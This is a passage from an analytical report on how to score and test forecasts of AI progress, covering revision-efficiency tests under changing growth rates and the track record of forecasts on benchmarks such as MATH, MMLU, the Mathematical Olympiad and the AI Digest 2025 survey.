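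In the earlier example, Ana thought a milestone was equally likely at any time in the next ten years, while Ben put 80 percent on years three to five and 10 percent on the first three years. When the milestone arrived after exactly 2.9 years, Ana had the better log score. If the evaluator knows only that it arrived between years 2.5 and 3.5, the scores change. Ana gave that interval a probability of 10 percent, for a score of −2.30, and Ben gave it 21.7 percent, for a score of −1.53. Ben now has the better score, which is fair because nobody knows whether the milestone came before or after the start of his main range.

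For a score built from Brier scores, the evaluator should count only the deadlines that fall on test dates, because each test shows whether the milestone has been reached. Counting every deadline outside the final interval would again make the weights depend on the outcome, which would reward misreporting.

Both methods assume that the test dates don't depend on the arrival date. If a laboratory runs a test only when it suspects success, the test dates contain information about the outcome. Regular testing, say every three months, avoids this.

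### Judges, and questions without an outcome

Precise criteria make rulings predictable, but they may not match what the question was meant to measure. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market, traders gave a 76 percent chance that Metaculus's question about general AI would resolve because of a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. A panel of judges can recognise a success that the criteria don't cover, or reject a system that met them by a trick. But forecasters must then predict how the judges will rule. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts". One trader bet on "no" because of specific criteria such as the Atari game, and another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

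Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they all misread the same vague phrase, the majority is no better than one judge. The evaluator also has to decide whether forecasters are predicting the panel's verdict or the share of judges who will say "yes". A forecaster who expects 23 percent of a panel to say that progress was rapid may be sure that most of the panel will disagree, so 23 percent isn't their probability that progress was rapid.

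Scorers can combine the two approaches by using precise criteria where they clearly apply and judges where they don't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* offers a starting point for Anthropic's loosely described forecast of "powerful AI". It turns the forecast into claims about what AI could automate, including AI research, most remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. It treats the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge fairly easily whether AI can automate AI research, but outsiders may have to wait if companies keep their best systems internal. A panel would be useful for the wide range of outcomes in which AI can do some of these things, or arguably can do them.

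If no ruling will ever come, the remaining option is to score forecasters against one another, for example by how well they predict the median answer of a later, better-informed group. This can reward careful thought about the evidence, but also conformity. If everyone reports 50 percent because they expect everyone else to, they all get perfect scores.

AI systems could provide a cheap reference group. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. The evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved. Agreement with them on a question that will never resolve is a sign of a good forecast only if their skill carries over to such questions, and that can't be tested on the question itself.

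## Do the tests still work when the pace of AI progress changes?

The tests work only in part. A coherent forecaster expects their future revisions to average zero, whether AI progress is steady, speeding up or erratic. But an outsider can check this only by comparing revisions with outcomes in many similar cases, and there are few similar cases when the pace keeps changing.

### Coherent beliefs and accurate ones

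The proof that revisions average zero does not depend on how AI progress behaves. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark record will end the year at 60 if the pace stays the same and at 80 if it doubles, and gives doubling a 30 percent chance. The forecast should be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66. When the forecaster finds out which case is true, the forecast will rise by 14 with probability 0.3 or fall by 6 with probability 0.7, so the average revision is zero.

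If the evidence supported a 60 percent chance of doubling, the average revision would be 0.6 × 14 − 0.4 × 6, or +6 points. The forecaster's numbers would still be coherent, but the probability of doubling would be wrong. To detect that error from outcomes, an analyst would need many occasions on which the pace might have doubled. Economists can pool decades of forecasts if they assume that errors in 1985 and 1995 came from roughly the same distribution. AI forecasts made in 2023 and 2026 are harder to pool.

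An analyst can check coherence without waiting for outcomes. In January, the analyst could ask this forecaster what they will forecast in July if the pace doubles, what they will forecast if it doesn't, and how likely doubling is. If the probability-weighted average of the two July forecasts isn't 66, something is wrong with the January forecast.

### Learning that growth has sped up

Suppose the best AI model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is one hour and has been doubling every seven months. A forecaster predicts what the horizon will be in two years and revises the prediction every quarter. The doubling time has just fallen to four months, but nobody knows this yet.

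It is easiest to count in doublings. The old growth rate was 3/7, or 0.43 doublings a quarter, and the new one is 3/4, or 0.75. Growth in any one quarter varies randomly around the underlying rate with a standard deviation of 0.4. The forecaster knows that the rate may have changed, so they start with an estimate of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives this starting estimate the same weight as four quarters of data, because 0.4²/0.2² = 4. After k quarters,

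estimated rate = (4 × 0.43 + growth so far) / (4 + k).

The forecast is the growth so far plus the estimated quarterly rate times the number of quarters left. The table leaves out the random variation, so growth is exactly 0.75 every quarter.

| Quarters elapsed | Estimated doubling time (months) | Forecast of the final horizon (hours) | Revision (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 11 | – |
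| 1 | 6.1 | 18 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 26 | +0.51 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 34 | +0.37 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 41 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 48 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 54 | +0.17 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 59 | +0.14 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 64 | +0.12 |

The forecaster used every quarter's data correctly, yet all eight revisions are upward. Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the previous one gives a slope of 0.63, about what would be expected from someone who moves only a third of the way to the correct forecast each time.

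The forecaster had considered a slowdown just as likely as a speed-up. If the doubling time had lengthened to 28 months, an equally large change in the growth rate, the revisions would have been the same size but downward. After the first upward revision, the forecaster had no reason to expect a second, having already moved the estimate as far as the evidence justified. Only someone who knew that the doubling time was four months could have predicted the next revision. All eight revisions resulted from one surprise, the faster growth. At the start, the forecaster had given growth at least this fast about a 5 percent chance.

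A worse forecaster could produce a similar path. Suppose someone assumes that the growth rate never changes and gives equal weight to every quarter, including 24 quarters from before the break. After two years, they would still estimate a doubling time of 5.9 months. Their revisions would also all be upward, shrinking from 0.41 to 0.25 doublings. They are wrong to assume that the rate can't change, but an analyst looking at a single path would have trouble telling the two forecasters apart. Giving old data less weight also has a drawback, because it makes a forecaster revise in response to noise whenever the pace hasn't changed.

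Forecasts of arrival dates show the same pattern. At the start, the first forecaster would expect a 64-hour horizon in month 42, but after a year they would expect it around month 27. The waiting effect moves the expected date later, so learning about faster growth can hide that effect completely.

The numbers in this example are close to real estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months, and 131 days for models since 2023. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days, or 109 under the older version of the test.

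### How many separate cases are there?

A forecaster who revises every quarter for three years makes 12 revisions. If the revisions are efficient, the standard error of their estimated autocorrelation is about 1/√12, or 0.29. An estimate would have to be above 0.57 or below −0.57 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true autocorrelation were 0.4, a sign of serious sluggishness, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 quarterly revisions, or 25 years.

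Following more milestones helps less than it seems to. Suppose an analyst tracks 20 milestones and the correlation between any two milestones' revisions in the same quarter is 0.6, because they all depend on the same new models. For estimating the average revision, the 20 milestones are worth

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6) = 1.6

independent ones. Even a thousand milestones would be worth only about 1.7.

Shared news affects the autocorrelation less, because two milestones distort the estimate in the same way only if they share news in both quarters being compared. The relevant correlation is therefore 0.6², or 0.36, and the 20 milestones are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. They lower the standard error from 0.29 to 0.18, whereas 20 independent milestones would lower it to 0.06.

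The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, but scores on AI benchmarks do seem to be strongly correlated. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Such an index would be of little use if scores on the benchmarks didn't tend to rise together. Someone who forecasts all 37 and underestimates the common trend will seem to have made 37 separate mistakes that in fact come from one.

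### Evidence that the pace has changed

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is some of the strongest evidence that the pace of progress has recently changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29.

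METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, for example about how difficult the test questions are, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

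METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this guess as they can the published scores. Cotra (2026), who didn't work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

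Forecasters who agree about every published score can still disagree about what changed, and therefore about the next score. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the gain over the next year would be about 24 points with a speed-up of 1.63 and about 29 with a speed-up of 1.9.

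Progress probably also sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also found that a line with a bend fits METR's data better than a straight one, even after a penalty for the added complexity. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so the newer acceleration seems to be in addition to the earlier one.

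Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their training. A forecaster who, in 2025, moved their dates for mathematics milestones closer but left their other dates unchanged may have read the evidence correctly.

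If the pace changed in April 2024 and again in October 2025, the steady period in between lasted six quarters. Six revisions give a standard error of about 0.41, which makes the test nearly useless. There may not be another steady period soon. Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves, in which case the growth rate would keep rising. Forecasters had given this possibility little weight. Even under the most aggressive model that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

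### Tests that allow for change

An ordinary test can miss failures that cancel out. If someone's forecasts are 2 points too low for ten years and 2 points too high for the next ten, their average error is zero. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, developed regression tests for such cases. They run the regression on a moving window of data and look at the window with the strongest evidence against the forecaster. The threshold for rejection has to be stricter because checking many windows makes it easier to find a bad one by chance. They found more evidence against efficiency than earlier tests had, both in the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts and in private surveys.

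These tests need enough data in each window, and AI forecasts rarely provide it. With 12 quarterly revisions split into windows of six, an autocorrelation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, even before the stricter threshold is applied.

The tests also don't allow for the time a forecaster needs to learn that the pace has changed. In the time-horizon example, the strongest evidence of inefficiency would come from the window just after the break, although the forecaster did nothing wrong. The test can show when the forecasts went wrong, but not whether anyone could have done better with the information available then.

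The relationship between revisions and errors can change too. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, studied inflation forecasts by 24 members of the Philadelphia Fed's panel between 1969 and 2014. They regressed each person's forecast errors on their revisions and found that the coefficients shifted over time. They interpret this to mean that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee, and that forecasters know this and adjust their methods. Few people have forecast AI milestones for nearly as long as these panel members, who each provided more than 50 observations.

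This finding makes it risky to correct a crowd's forecasts using its past habits. Suppose the slope of each revision on the previous one has been 0.5, so a reader adds half of the latest revision to the crowd's current forecast. If β is the slope from now on, the predictable part of the reader's error is proportional to (β − 0.5)², compared with β² without the correction, so the correction helps only if β stays above 0.25. If a break surprises the crowd and it starts reacting faster, the correction will probably make the forecast worse.

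### Betting against the forecaster

Analysts will want to check AI forecasts as the results come in, but repeated testing makes them more likely to reject a good forecaster by chance. If they run an ordinary test at the 5 percent level every quarter and stop at the first significant result, they will reject a perfect forecaster about 20 percent of the time over 12 quarters.

A *sequential test* avoids this, and one way to build it is through imaginary bets. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster at odds set by the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives a milestone a 20 percent chance and the skeptic thinks it is 40. The skeptic can choose a bet that multiplies their money by 0.4/0.2 = 2 if the milestone arrives and by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if it doesn't. If the forecaster is right, the average multiplier is

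0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

The skeptic's money is then a martingale. Because it can never fall below zero, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, for the same reason that a 5 percent forecast should turn into a "yes" at most 5 percent of the time. An analyst can therefore check after every bet and reject the forecasts if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This guarantee holds even if the pace of AI progress changes between bets, because each bet uses the forecaster's latest probability.

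The skeptic can also bet on revisions, so testing can begin years before a question resolves. If they put all their money on "yes" when the forecast is 20 percent and sell when it reaches 26 percent, they end up with 1.3 times as much money.

But the test still needs many outcomes. If the skeptic is right about the 40 percent, the logarithm of their money grows by an average of 0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75, or 0.105, per question. Reaching $20 takes about 29 such questions, settled one after another. If one new model settles a dozen questions on the same day, the skeptic can't compound the winnings, because the forecaster had no chance to update between questions. The skeptic has to divide their money among the 12 bets, so even if all 12 milestones arrive, it only doubles.

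A rejection means the forecaster's probabilities were wrong. This can happen to a coherent forecaster who started with a reasonable belief about growth and was unlucky.

### Beating a simple extrapolation

An analyst can instead ask whether the forecaster did better than a trend line. A break in the trend makes both less accurate, so the comparison is still meaningful when the pace changes. The analyst can produce the trend forecasts with the procedure from Epoch AI's study of acceleration, which fits a curve to the data available up to some date, uses it to predict later results, then adds one more data point and repeats. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

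The result depends heavily on which trend line the analyst chooses. In the time-horizon example, the horizon reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The three forecasts made at the one-year mark are as follows.

| Forecast made after one year | Predicted horizon (hours) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, doubling every seven months | 26 | 1.29 |
| The forecaster | 41 | 0.64 |
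| Trend of the past year only | 64 | 0 |

The forecaster easily beats the old trend but loses to the recent one. The recent trend does this well only because the example leaves out random variation. With that variation included, a growth rate estimated from four quarters has a standard error of 0.2 doublings a quarter, which adds up to 0.8 doublings over the next year. If the pace hadn't changed, the old trend would usually have predicted better.

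The analyst should therefore choose the trend line, and how much past data it uses, before seeing the results. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others, but several other accelerating curves did almost as well. The pair would also be an unfair standard for a forecast made in early 2024, because nobody outside the companies could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first ones came out.

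## How good have forecasts of AI benchmark scores for a fixed date been?

Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on well-known benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. They did better in 2025, when the median forecast in a survey of 421 people was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. Of all AI forecasts, these are the most similar to economists' forecasts of yearly growth. But most of the forecasters answered only once, so there is much more evidence about how accurate they are than about how well they revise their forecasts.

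### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Its forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts for four benchmarks with the results. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In Adversarial CIFAR-10, a model classifies images altered to fool it, and in Something Something v2, it recognizes actions in short videos.

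| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | Somewhat lower than forecast |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | Somewhat higher than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far into the upper tails of the crowd's distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss, but forecasters without that limit also did badly on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026. The score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind crowd expected too much progress on MATH.

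The crowd's forecast of 12.7 percent for MATH was about 38 points too low, because the record result of 50.3 percent, from Google's model Minerva, happened to be published on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high. The crowd's more serious mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump that large. Few people had tried to do well on MATH at the time, so there was little reason to be confident that the record would rise slowly.

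Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), after spending one hour on them with his research group. The MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month and would have reached 85 percent by the target date at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, so he assumed 60 percent of the old pace and got 71 percent. He also added up the likely gains from particular improvements, such as more training data and better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and allowed a 12 percent chance of no significant progress. After seeing Metaculus's median of 74, he settled on 73.

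| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Metaculus | 74 | Similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low. A month before Hypermind's forecasts closed, Steinhardt had pointed out that its MMLU forecast of 72.5 percent was below the 74.2 percent already achievable by combining the strengths of two existing models. Some of the crowd's predictions may have been left over from 2021.

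In 2022 Metaculus forecasters also expected a MATH record of 88 percent in 2025. The record had reached 94.8 percent by 1 January of that year, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The crowd's last forecast on that question, 95 percent, was close, but it came when almost nothing was left to predict.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

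The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school students, with six problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question asked when AI would win Olympiad gold. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability participants gave to this result and to the results on three benchmarks, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

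| Outcome | Experts on AI (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| MATH result | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU result | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5 | 20.1 |

In late 2021, before the tournament began, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold by the end of 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

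All of these forecasts get poor Brier scores, from about 0.7 for Yudkowsky to 0.95 for the superforecasters, whereas a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. But this is a single event, and events given an 8 percent chance should sometimes happen. Yudkowsky gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally on this subject should now favor Yudkowsky by at least two to one, which is far from conclusive. The superforecasters' record is harder to excuse because they were too pessimistic on all four questions, although the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the errors are not independent.

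The tournament covered much more than AI. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules work well for unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned, but a forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong.

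People who kept updating did somewhat better on the Olympiad. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, whose deadline was the end of 2025, the price rose by 20 and then 30 percentage points around reports that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard. It was at 45 percent later, before the gold result. Those two jumps alone produced a movement of 0.13, more than half of the 0.25 expected from the most uncertain question.

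In early 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. Gemini's result didn't settle the question because the AI must be open-source, which makes the milestone harder to reach. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post noticed that Metaculus's date for Olympiad gold hardly moved after Minerva's success on MATH. If forecasters underreacted, the mistake was serious, because the surprise should have made them doubt their forecasts for mathematics generally.

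### The AI Digest survey for the end of 2025

AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table includes all seven survey questions with numerical answers.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
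|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
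| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's model o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was wrong by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the later starting values would have been wrong by 30 points. So the respondents anticipated most of the progress, though they missed by a wide margin on Cybench.

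Respondents could also give 80 percent intervals, and fewer than half did. About 77 percent of those intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80 percent. The share was 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified, 70 for Cybench and 58 for revenue. However, the survey has only seven numerical outcomes, which is too few to establish that the respondents were well calibrated. All 146 people who gave valid intervals for SWE-bench Verified, for example, were predicting the same number. If that number lands near the middle of the crowd's forecasts, even intervals that are much too narrow will often contain it.

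The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave 60 percent to a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved "yes", for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. The weapons question accounts for most of that score, and without it the average would be 0.14. In mid-2025, AI Digest thought that OpenAI's new risk framework had made the weapons question impossible to resolve.

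People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Neither result gives much reason to use benchmark forecasts to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

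### Why the 2025 forecasts missed

Several of the forecasts that missed used a wrong starting value. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Adding the median respondent's expected gain of 27 points to the correct starting value gives 72 percent, which would have halved the error.

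Some respondents also argued that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of drawing attention to their models' ability to hack. Others said only that the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from past scores.

The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents reasoned that companies were competing to do well on it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the record didn't get closer to 90 percent. The error may come partly from o3's score of 71.7 percent, which some respondents used as their starting point. AI Digest later refused to count that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, and put the record for December 2024 at 62 percent. Starting almost 10 points too high could explain the whole 7-point error, although other respondents seem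 to have started from 55.

The revenue figures were out of date too. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which would have removed 40 percent of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, while many respondents had extended earlier rates of two to three times a year.

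Respondents made a different kind of mistake on the weapons question. They doubted that AI could give much practical help to people without expert training, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 provided it. No trend line would have shown this in advance. The same is true of public concern, where respondents assumed that voters would soon share their worries.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. Evaluators can score its forecasts after 31 December, but these have a new target date, so they don't revise the 2025 forecasts.

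Forecasts on Metaculus's question about the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 can be tracked over time, because its 755 forecasters can update whenever they like. The median of 96.5 and the range of 94.4 to 98.3 probably date from July, like the "weakly general" AI forecast. A four-point range would be unremarkable with two months left and a record already in the nineties, but it is a more confident forecast five months before the deadline. One recorded median and range are enough to score the forecast, but testing the revisions requires the question's full history.

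The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed for studying revisions. It surveys the same people every month and is due to continue until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. However, the panel gets new questions in most months. The first question it repeated, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

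Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These figures cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so the change isn't due to newcomers. They all revised after the same nine months of news, so their revisions count as roughly one. Nobody can score it until 2040.

The same survey asked what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

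Extrapolating the trend would have shown the experts that their median forecast might be too low. Their median implies that the record would double about every seven months. If it instead doubled every 131 days, the pace of METR's usual measure, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast required a large one.

In another round of the survey, in early 2026, the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The panel's forecasts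 aren't yet wrong, because they were about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them, but even the superforecasters' date now looks late.

In August 2026, Cotra scored ten forecasts she had made in January, in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given AI an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. By August, AI had clearly done two of the first five. It had played Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and it had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, where several systems got all 42 points. It had probably done a third, making a simple video game. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and it was still far from being able to organize a wedding.

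If Cotra is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the first five tasks and one of the second five by 31 December, so this count is close to what she predicted. She thinks milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she expected. She may be right, but no milestone can be counted as missed until the deadline passes.

### Which of these forecasts can test revisions?

| Forecasts | When people answered | Usable for a revision test? |
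|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH and MMLU | 2021 and 2022 | Yes, but for very few outcomes |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Two main stages in 2022 | One revision for each question |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Once | Only by comparing people who answered before and after o3 |
| Metaculus and Manifold questions | Continuously | Yes, with each question's full history |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Monthly, mostly on new questions | Only for repeated questions |
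| Surveys of AI researchers | 2016 and 2022 | Only by comparing two groups of people |

Rose Hadshar notes that the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The superforecasters made one large correction, raising their forecasts for MATH in the tournament's second stage. Their first forecasts had a 95th percentile of 55 percent, only slightly above the score that Minerva had just achieved.

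The surveys of researchers asked about the same 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay, with the same wording six years apart. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander calculates that the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. He places this halfway between an ideal forecaster, who would name the same year each time unless something new happened, and one who always says that success is the same number of years away. But the ideal forecaster's date should also move later as time passes without the milestone, because of the waiting effect. If someone thinks a milestone is equally likely at any time within some period, and six years of that period pass without it, their median date moves exactly three years later.

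The second survey's main failure was that it included milestones AI had already reached. For example, AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for this was 2027. Only about 6 percent of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so we can't learn much about how individuals revised their forecasts by comparing the two years.

Three cases include an early forecast of a benchmark score, a later forecast for the same date and the outcome. They allow a simple version of Nordhaus's regression of forecast errors on revisions. The slope is zero if the crowd is efficient and 1 if it moves only halfway to the correct forecast.

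| Outcome | Early forecast | Later forecast | Result | Revision | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 21 | 64.1 | 69.6 | +43.1 | +5.5 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52 | 88 | At least 94.8 | +36 | +6.8 |
| FrontierMath, December 2025 | About 11 | About 51 | 40.7 | About +40 | About −10 |

Hypermind made the early MATH forecasts in August 2021. The later ones are from the summer of 2022, when Hypermind forecast the 2023 score and Metaculus forecast the 2025 score. The FrontierMath forecasts are the AI Digest medians from before and after o3. They are calculated from Epoch AI's statement that the first was about 30 points too low and the second about 10 points too high.

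With only three cases, it makes sense to leave out the intercept. The slope is then the sum of each revision times the error left after it, divided by the sum of the squared revisions. This gives 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.14. On this evidence, the crowds moved more than halfway to the actual scores. Leaving out FrontierMath raises the slope to 0.15, a sign of slight underreaction.

The early forecasts were too low by 49, 43 and 30 points, so most of the error came from the crowds' starting estimates rather than their response to news. This conclusion is tentative because both MATH revisions followed the same surprise, and in two of the three cases different people made the early and revised forecasts. The cases are also unusual because people revisited the questions after a dramatic result that was hard to miss. Crowds may respond much less well to a year of small improvements.

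To test that, we would need forecasts collected on a regular schedule, not only after news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording each forecaster's accuracy. If the organizers also asked the same people about the same dates every quarter, a two-year question would produce up to seven revisions per person instead of one.

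## What do the published revisions of AGI dates show?

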